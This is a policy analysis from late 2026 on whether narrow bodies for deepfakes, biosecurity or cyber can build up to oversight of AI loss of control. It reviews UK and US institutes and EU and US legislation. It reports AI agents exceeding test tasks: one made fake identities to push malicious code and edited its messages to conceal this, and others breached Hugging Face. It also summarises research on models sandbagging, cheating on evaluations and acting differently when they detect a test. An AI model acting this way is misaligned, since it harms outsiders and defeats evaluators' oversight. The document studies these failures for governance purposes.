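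The European Union's ban covers the tools as well. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has prohibited marketing or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or that makes child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers need adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or detection of abuse (Kitson 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The ban is much closer to Leahy's proposal than the American law is, because it makes developers responsible for what other people can do with their systems.

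National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban. On the ban's first day, the European Commission used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

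Officials who apply the ban will learn some model testing, because they will have to check whether AI systems' safeguards work. But they will test only whether a determined user can get a forbidden picture, and a system that passes could still disobey its users in every other respect.

The European Union also reversed the order of the narrow-first strategy, passing a broad AI law in 2024 and adding the ban on nudification two years later. By then, the AI Office already supervised the most capable general models under a code of practice that lists loss of control among the risks developers should assess. Anything the office learns about loss of control will come from that supervision, not from the ban.

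### Biology: screening orders and testing novices

Biosecurity officials can counter AI-assisted biological weapons mainly by having companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and by testing whether AI models help amateurs make them. Both measures are separate from the legal list of dangerous pathogens, which governs laboratories.

In DNA screening, a company compares each ordered sequence with a database of dangerous ones and verifies the customer's identity. Governments mostly do not require it. The American framework of 2024 was meant to make federally funded researchers buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise it. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary.

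Screening can stop a dangerous order from an AI system as well as from a person, but AI makes dangerous sequences harder to recognise. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that screening software missed many redesigned versions of known toxins. After the software's makers updated it, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Customer checks are more vulnerable to an AI system acting alone, which could pose as a researcher. In July 2026 an AI agent did something similar, inventing several people to deceive a software developer.

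The best evidence on whether models help amateurs comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Participants attempted tasks that together resemble the work of recreating a virus. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

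With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated from the pooled results that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that models hindered people. The trial ran in summer 2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar one with the much stronger models of 2026.

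The result is still a useful check on written tests. According to Computer Weekly's account of UK AISI's first trends report, from December 2025, some AI systems now outscore researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge. Hong and colleagues' participants had access to much of that knowledge and mostly failed anyway, because laboratory work also takes practice.

But the trial measured what a person could do with a model's help, which is little evidence of what a model could do on its own. A model acting alone would not be limited by an amateur's poor laboratory skills, but it would have to hire a laboratory or deceive someone who worked in one. The trial's results would also be falsely reassuring if a model deliberately gave poor advice, because the AI group would then do no better than the other group.

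Trained refusals, filters and account limits are all designed for human users. Removing dangerous biology from a model's training data is a partial exception, because a model can't use what it never learned, whether a person is directing it or it is acting on its own. UK AISI reported in October 2026 that this filtering was effective for openly available protein models and did little damage to their other abilities. The effect may not last, though, because people can train the models further. On the same day, the institute published a test of whether AI coding agents could rebuild biological software from a published description. If they can, limiting who may download such software will protect people less than it does now.

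A biosecurity body would therefore be most useful when an AI system needed something physical. Its staff could warn DNA suppliers, trace an order and ask contract laboratories to check their customers. They would probably be no better than the FTC at working out what the system was trying to do, unless they had access to the model.

### Cyber: the test that caught more than it was looking for

UK AISI measures how well AI models can attack computer networks by testing them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that resemble real ones. An agent must reach a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, over many steps without help. In May 2026 a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance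 rapidly in new AISI tests*.

The institute runs these misuse tests to learn what a capable criminal could achieve, so its staff switch off the developer's filters. In the cyber tests, they also used to give the agent access to the open internet. In late July 2026 they ran a challenge 122 times with seven models to compare an old cyber range with a new one. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source software project, and they stopped all the runs within an hour.

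UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents took outside the test, all aimed at real people or organisations. Staff reviewing the runs found these actions in 10 of the 122.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

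In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the malicious code. When somebody questioned the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The nine Mythos runs are therefore not independent, and most of the actions came from one agent's long effort.

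The institute found no resulting harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert. Its own choices had also contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without breaking the rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

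In December 2025 the UK government announced that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Less than eight months later, a test built to measure what criminals could do with AI recorded an agent deceiving a stranger on its own initiative. This is the strongest evidence that a body with a narrow task can detect the larger problem of systems acting on their own. Work on deepfakes and biology has produced no comparable finding.

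Cybersecurity testers can use the same test record to check for both misuse and misalignment, because it includes all of the hundreds of actions an agent takes. Breaking into a system is misuse if a person ordered it and misalignment if nobody did. This approach doesn't carry over to deepfakes or biology. In a biology test, the model mostly answers questions, so there are few actions to examine.

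The evidence has two weaknesses. Staff noticed the problem through ordinary security monitoring, three days after the behaviour began, because nobody was watching the agents as they worked. The institute also helped create the problem by putting agents on the open internet with their filters off, which suggests that a cyber body without good security could cause the kind of accident it exists to prevent.

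UK AISI's staff then recreated the test in a full simulation to find out why the model had acted as it did (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). A purely cyber office could not have done this so easily. Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models, though less often.

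According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), they also tried to correct the model by repeatedly editing the summary from which it continued its work to state plainly that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked about as often as before. Anthropic ran its own analysis, restarting the model from one point in the original record. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026), Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

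The institute could do this work because it already employed alignment researchers. In April 2026 UK AISI had described tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, as part of its work on loss of control. A narrow test detected the problem, but it took people with a broader task to explain it. A cyber office that employed only experts in network attacks would probably still have stopped the runs and fixed its security, but it might have treated the incident as a leak.

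The institute's later tests show what the combination can do. In September 2026 it reported that in 29.2% of simulated runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its filters off, carried out an attack on software suppliers that nobody had requested. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The agents could not reach real targets.

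### The breach of Hugging Face

Two weeks before the institute's incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cyber evaluation. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August, on the same day as separate reports by METR and Redwood Research, both non-profits that study dangerous AI behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although the testers had believed the agents were isolated from each other. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents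 mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation scored them, and cared less about stealing the answers.

A test that ran one agent at a time would have missed most of this. Evaluators of misuse usually measure how far a single agent can get, but the investigators of this breach had to work out what hundreds of agents did together. UK AISI's agents also helped one another, though on a much smaller scale.

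No government body discovered the breach or wrote the main reports on it. The victim noticed first, the developer took four more days to recognise the agents as its own, and the outside investigators presumably needed OpenAI's cooperation to read the records. Even a public cyber office with a narrow mandate would have had a clear role, because the breach was an intrusion into a company's network. It could have taken the victim's report, demanded records and warned other companies. A deepfake or biosecurity office would have had no grounds to get involved.

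Anthropic had similar trouble in cyber tests built by one outside partner. It reviewed four incidents in which the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration mistake had connected it. These incidents are weaker evidence of misalignment than the British case, because Claude had been misinformed about its situation. Anthropic then searched its records for other incidents. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an automated scan had flagged and found nothing else as serious. Nobody could read that many transcripts by hand, but a check by a model from the same family is less reassuring if models in that family might share a fault.

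By the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, UK AISI staff had also scanned about 40,000 of their old evaluation transcripts for behaviour they might have missed. Any testing body therefore has good reason to keep full records, even if it has no plan to study misalignment.

### When a model may recognise the test

Testing for misuse aims to find a model's best performance, so testers remove filters, provide tools and allow plenty of computing time. Testers looking for misalignment need to see how the model usually behaves, and it may behave differently if it recognises the test. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, is therefore a much bigger problem for them, and researchers have begun to measure it.

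In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92. Both did better when the transcript showed an agent carrying out a task, the kind of test that matters most for loss of control.

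AI models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports that training OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, reduced the rate of those actions from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the paper shows that it took fewer covert actions when it thought so than when it didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory.

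It is hard to hide a test from the AI agent being tested. In April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source agent inside a sealed test environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline.

Models that underperform on purpose are also hard to catch. In an exercise the institute published in December 2025, one team trained some models to hide their abilities, and another team tried ten methods to identify them but could not do so reliably. Showing a model one correct example of the task usually restored its full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. The method would still be useful to misuse testers, who only need to know what the model can do.

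Models can also inflate their scores by cheating. In July 2026 the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating is also a warning about a model's conduct, and a body that recorded only the scores would miss this more important finding.

Researchers had mostly worried that a model would behave well in a test and badly outside it. Mythos 5 did nearly the reverse, using the idea that it was in a simulation as a reason to attack real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. This seems right for a model that will work unsupervised, because a mistaken belief that nobody is real could do as much damage as a bad intention.

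Newer Anthropic models behaved better in replays of the incident, but the two organisations that studied it most closely disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic differ on whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. A biosecurity office would rarely face this kind of dispute. If a model tries to design a pathogen and fails, it matters little to the office whether the model knew it was being tested.

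### Which tools carry over

Access to models is the most valuable thing a narrow body can acquire. UK AISI could run its cyber tests with the filters off because developers trusted it, and it used the same access to investigate why Mythos 5 had misbehaved. UK AISI says that by the end of 2025 it was working with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere under agreements with the British government. A biosecurity office that negotiated similar access could later use it for other tests, if the agreement was not limited to biology. The FTC gets no such access from its removal rules. But the British agreements are voluntary, and a company could grant less access once testers look for faults in its model as well as ways dangerous customers could misuse it.

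Secure test facilities need substantial changes before they can be used to test systems that act on their own. UK AISI had isolated its test machines from its other systems, and that barrier held, but the institute had not expected an agent to use its permitted internet connection against strangers. Its staff now have to justify each decision to allow internet access, and they are building monitoring that can block an agent while it works. They also recommend that evaluators assume a capable model may try to exceed its task. A body that had tested only for misuse would have no particular reason to take these precautions until something went wrong.

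Technical staff can often switch subjects, within limits. Cyber specialists know how to trace what an agent did, and security testers who attack computer systems can also attack the systems meant to catch a misbehaving agent. UK AISI's staff were doing this with AI companies' internal monitors by July 2026. Virologists and consumer lawyers would have much more to learn. Any of these bodies would also need to hire people who can distinguish a model's stated reasons from the causes of its behaviour, as the early CDC had to hire epidemiologists.

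Incident reporting is the one useful practice that bodies dealing with all three threats encourage. The FTC has a complaints website for victims of nonconsensual intimate images, DNA suppliers can report suspicious orders, and UK AISI told GitHub, which hosted the software project, about its agents' actions and published its own mistakes. Victim reports work best when victims know that something has happened. Hugging Face knew, but if an agent deceived engineers at its own developer, there might be no victim to complain. A law on loss of control would therefore need to require developers to report what they find in their own records.

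Removal orders, customer checks and novice trials do not carry over to the oversight of systems that act on their own. A large deepfake office could do all its work well without employing anyone who has tested how a model behaves. Of the three starting points, cybersecurity would teach an institution by far the most about these systems, provided that its testers record what agents do as well as whether they succeed.

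Being able to detect a problem also doesn't mean being able to stop it. UK AISI ended its own runs within an hour and told the companies concerned, but it did not decide whether Anthropic's customers could keep using Mythos 5. The US government had gone further in June, when it imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model over national security. According to Kumari, Anthropic had to suspend access until officials lifted the restrictions around the end of the month. An old power with a narrow purpose had interrupted the release of two advanced models. Export controls would probably do much less about a model that a company kept to itself and ran on its own computers, as OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

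## How the American and British AI institutes' remits have changed since 2023

UK AISI and CAISI started with broad remits, unlike the institutions the narrow-first strategy proposes. The British and American governments founded them in November 2023 to examine almost any serious risk from advanced AI, then renamed them in 2025 with narrower purposes in mind. What followed is easy to misread because an institute's name, official remit, work, funding and legal powers can each change independently.

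### Wide remits without powers

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley Park summit and promised that it would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. The government asked it to test advanced models, do basic research on safety, and share what it learned. The tests were originally meant to cover misuse, effects on society, and loss of control. Ministers said the institute would not be a regulator.

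The Biden administration announced its own institute in the same week and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. According to MeriTalk, the institute was meant to lead American efforts on AI safety and trust, including evaluating advanced models. Companies took part voluntarily.

Neither institute has ever had its own authorizing law. Both started out rather like the later CDC, able to study almost any topic but without the power to order anyone to act.

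### Britain: a new name and much the same work

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025. The government said the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

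The announcement's examples are all cases of misuse, but the institute also continued its research on misalignment, consistent with Kyle's statement at the time that its work would not change. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund that started with £15 million for research on keeping advanced systems to the aims people intend. The institute's misalignment research was still going on in 2026, when its staff investigated Mythos 5.

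The institute's security remit turned out to be broad enough for staff to keep studying loss of control, because a system that breaks into somebody's network is a security problem whether or not a person told it to. This is mildly encouraging for the narrow-first strategy. But the institute had recruited its alignment researchers while its remit was wider, and a body founded for security alone might never have hired them.

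### America: two new names and a shorter list of risks

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the American institute in June 2025. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the institute's primary role as more or less the same. It would still test models, write voluntary guidance and deal with the industry on the government's behalf.

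A second change followed in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order, described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order for now defines the term as the same technology that federal law already calls AI. The term therefore has little to do with the superintelligence that ControlAI wants to prohibit.

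The center's official remit hardly changed when it was renamed a second time. In late November 2026, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still described it as industry's main point of contact in the government. SSTI, a non-profit that follows science policy, had summarised its role the same way in 2025. NIST's description says evaluations will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and does not mention alignment or loss of control.

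Staff could still read that sentence broadly. "Such as" leaves the list open, and since the summer of 2026 an AI system's unauthorised attack on a company has clearly been a demonstrable risk. Under the remit, staff also look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", which is close to a description of misalignment, but only in foreign adversaries' systems. With permission, an engineer who can find hidden behaviour in a Chinese model could use much the same methods to look for it in an American one.

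Some of the center's work goes in this direction. Its initiative on standards for AI agents includes research on agent security and identity, and it has published a study of how agents cheat on evaluations. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research on models at OpenAI. But much of its output in spring 2026 was closer to Lutnick's priorities, including an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and an agreement to help the government test AI before buying it. The center has no fund for alignment research like Britain's.

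### Money, staff and access to ministers

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its actual funding at about $15 million, because the center also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years.

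UK AISI has almost six times as much money as its American counterpart according to Transformer, and about eight times as much according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), published by ABC News. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff, although the companies whose models it most wants to test are American.

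UK AISI seems to find more vulnerabilities than CAISI. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several, and CAISI with none. The comparison may be a little unfair, since CAISI can report its findings privately and the White House had by then restricted what it could publish, but it fits the difference in the two institutes' resources.

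Neither institute can compel a company to do anything. UK AISI's influence comes from its contacts. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, as its interim director. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and supplies evidence to regulators. The Labour government said in late 2024 that it would put the institute on an independent footing, but the institute still has no basis in statute, and a less interested prime minister could legally ignore its advice.

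### CAISI in the first half of 2026

CAISI had little influence in 2026, in large part because of the White House. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead it. Burns came from Anthropic and had researched how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so he was an unusually good candidate to keep misalignment on the agenda. The White House forced him out after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

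His successor, Chris Fall, lasted three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported on 21 July that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the center in the meantime. CAISI still had no permanent head in November.

The center also lost most of its ability to speak publicly. In May officials took down an announcement of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out a new executive order. Some officials resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A national security memo from the same month discussed AI threats but left CAISI out. Testing continued in private. The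 halt in publishing may not have been total, since NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, but the Associated Press was still reporting the halt in November.

CAISI's internal testing appears to have had little effect on the government's decisions. In June the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before it went offline, and officials briefed Fall on what it could do. According to Transformer, the outcome depended mainly on advisers and business leaders the president listened to, such as the former AI adviser David Sacks, the chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

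One would expect Transformer to give a sympathetic account of CAISI, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports work on AI safety. But the Hindustan Times story describes the same struggle, and adds that OpenAI was among those defending the center. Companies that preferred technical testers to security officials had become the center's best-organised supporters.

Because CAISI sits inside a general agency, its superiors can easily add or remove work. In 2026 they removed some, which required neither a legislative vote nor a change to CAISI's remit.

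### Whether the Hugging Face breach widened the mandate

The breach of July 2026 was close to an ideal test of the strategy. OpenAI's agents had just attacked a real company without being instructed to, and CAISI, a small public body for testing AI, already existed and had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington. On 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wrote the bill to give CAISI a legal basis, told a House hearing that "the loss of control at OpenAI" underscored the urgency of the center's mission. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that the center could use more resources.

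Four and a half months later, the center's budget had not risen, its official list of risks was the same, and it had gained no power to demand records from OpenAI or anyone else. It had also become even less independent. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had begun reporting informally to the White House.

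Some people welcome that move because they think a center closer to the president might get more attention and money. Britain's institute does benefit from such closeness. The worry in Washington is that officials who want quick releases could soften or bury findings, and the halt on publishing gives some support to that worry.

The breach did widen the subjects that American politicians talk about. Trump and the heads of several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026), it covers unauthorised access to technical systems as well as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and asks companies to monitor their models' alignment during training and use. On 3 December the signatories agreed that by the end of the year each will form an internal team, hire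 an external auditor and announce a process for ensuring, in the White House's words, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* adds that board committees are to meet by the end of January.

This is the closest the federal government has come to a rule about systems acting on their own. It is voluntary, the companies hire their own auditors, and the administration has not said how it will check compliance, a job CAISI could have done.

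In October Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, again giving new work to a new group rather than to the American institute. The force has 120 days to recommend policy on cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards, and to review how companies report breaches.

Wheatley (2026), in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, reports that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November, citing the Hugging Face attack. George Whitesides, a co-chair, named loss of control as a danger alongside catastrophic misuse. The caucus plans to bring together developers, independent experts and officials after an incident to tell lawmakers what happened. A well-funded CAISI with access to company records would be the natural body for that job.

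Two explanations seem plausible for why CAISI did not gain from the crisis. It was weak when the crisis came, with an outgoing director, little money and no right to investigate. The White House had also already decided that it wanted security officials in charge, so any new authority was likely to go to them. The delay alone is not conclusive, since Congress took about eight months to pass the 1938 drug law after the elixir deaths, and an election fell in the middle of this period. But an existing office evidently does not gain from a crisis automatically.

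### The bills and what has become law

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the main federal measures on advanced AI, and the executive actions bound no developer.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | What it contains | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | 26 February | A legal basis for CAISI, voluntary standards | Introduced |
| Executive order on advanced AI security | 2 June | Voluntary government access to models for up to 30 days before wider sharing | In force, details secret |
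| Great American AI Act | 4 June | CAISI in law at $100 million a year, incident reports, limits on state laws | A draft, since split into separate bills |
| H.R. 9363 | 25 June (committee vote) | CAISI in law at $20 million a year | No floor vote reported |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 23 July | Audits, incident reports and risk assessments for the largest developers | In committee, under revision |
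| White House accord | 29 September | Internal controls, auditors, board committees | Voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force | October | Recommendations within 120 days | At work |
| American AI Security Act | 10 November | Compulsory pre-release reviews by the National Security Agency (NSA) | In committee |

H.R. 9363 would complete the first step for CAISI and help with the second, since agencies created by statute have tended to last longer. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say how much the center needed. Transformer gives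 another reason, a House rule that capped the bill at $20 million. The bill also orders a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more authority.

MeriTalk notes that a version of the Senate bill cleared committee by voice vote in 2024, so senators have favoured a legal basis for the center for two years without enacting one. The bill's safeguards concern chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats. Obernolte argued in January that it is unhealthy for each new administration to create its own agency. Kratsios supported him, but wanted the center to concentrate on technical standards, the work NIST is known for. Both men want a statute, but they disagree about what the center is for, and somebody will have to settle that if the bill passes.

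The wider proposals predate the breach. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a draft that would have required large developers to report critical safety incidents. According to Transformer, it would also have moved CAISI out of NIST and let it license the organisations that audit models, a role close to a regulator's.

The draft covered so much that, as one bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Its sponsors therefore split it up. The parts that belonged to the Science Committee moved quickly, but the FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules, went to another committee and was still waiting for a hearing in September. Obernolte hoped to combine the parts for a vote in December. Any that Congress has not passed by the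 time the new one meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The breach may have influenced the FRONTIER Act's contents more than its progress. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original bill as a set of duties that vary with the developer's size. The bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since been rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version expands incident reporting and adds audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not endorsed the changes.

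A competing bill, Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, would go back to a short list of threats. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that it would make developers give the NSA access to their models before release. Reviewers would look for capabilities that enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and a company could generally release a model only after following their recommendations. The bill is the closest thing in Congress to what supporters of the narrow-first strategy want because it would give a narrow institution real power, though that power would go to an intelligence agency that works largely in secret.

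Secrecy is already a problem with the June order. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework by the beginning of August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that outsiders could not tell what standards it set or which companies had taken part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials later refused to hand over key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them. Test results can't do much to persuade legislators that wider powers are necessary if legislators can't see them.

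The new Democratic majorities will probably look into these changes. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, predicts questions about how CAISI's mission changed with its names and whether it is still independent. But according to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special House panel on AI because they want to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

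### Europe and the states: broad laws without a narrow body first

The European Union legislated without first setting up a narrow AI agency. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 as a law about particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. ChatGPT appeared while the act was still being negotiated, and negotiators added a chapter on general-purpose models. The act became law in 2024, and the Commission created its AI Office that year to enforce the new chapter.

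Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of these models, test the models, order changes, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the act defines by their effects on health, safety, rights and society rather than by a closed list of weapons. The act probably comes closer to broad oversight than any other existing law.

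It still has a gap that the events of July exposed. The duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, and it is doubtful how far they cover systems it uses only internally, such as the agents behind the Hugging Face breach. The powers are only four months old, so it is too soon to know whether officials will use the strongest of them.

A failed AI bill in California led to a weaker law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made developers of very large models responsible for preventing catastrophes and required them to be able to shut the models down. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, to the state's emergency services office. The law relies on publicity and modest fines, and gives no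 one the power to halt training.

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier safety laws, and Illinois and California have passed laws on outside audits of developers. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, so the broad law there came before the institution. These laws may not last in their present form. Trahan's office told Saxena that the federal package would "federalize" the frontier laws of all three states, although Trahan's revised bill would override only state laws weaker than its own.

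A narrow AI body is therefore not a precondition for a broad law. The EU relied on its large existing regulatory bureaucracy, and California on its existing emergency office. An earlier specialist body might have given them more expertise. The Commission now needs people who can test a model for deception, and UK AISI has spent three years training such people. The US federal government has had a specialist body since 2023 but still has neither a narrow AI statute nor a broad one, which suggests that the main obstacle there is Congress, not the order in which advocates make their requests.

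The European law also shows how breadth can lead to delay. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as software for hiring, lending and school admissions, were to apply from August 2026. Technical standards were late, many national authorities were unprepared, and companies complained about the expense. In July the EU postponed these rules to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

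The delay applied to the part of the act that affects thousands of ordinary businesses, while the powers over general-purpose models, which cover a few very large developers, kept their original date. Broad oversight doesn't have to include software that sorts job applications, and a campaign that left such software out would face fewer opponents. Reopening the act was still risky, since legislators could have weakened the chapter on advanced models. Instead, they added the ban on nudification tools.

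## When starting narrow beats asking for broad oversight at once

The EU passed a fairly broad law without a narrow body to build on, so broad oversight is possible without starting narrow. Whether starting narrow is better depends on a few probabilities that nobody knows precisely but that people can write down and debate.

### The calculation

Suppose that advocates have T years before AI systems are beyond anyone's power to correct. Four chances matter:

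- q is the chance that they win the narrow body.
- w is the chance that the body, once it exists, widens its mandate to advanced AI in general within T years.
- u is the chance that its tools then fit the larger danger.
- d is the chance that a direct campaign wins broad oversight within the same T years.

Starting narrow is better for reaching broad oversight when q × w × u is greater than d. For simplicity, w also accounts for whether the body survives and public demand continues, since a body that closes or loses its supporters won't widen.

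The simplest way to estimate w is to assume that the body is equally likely to widen at any time, at a yearly rate h. Then w = 1 − e^(−hT), where e is about 2.718. If h is 1/4, the average wait is four years, and the chance of widening in the first year is about 22%.

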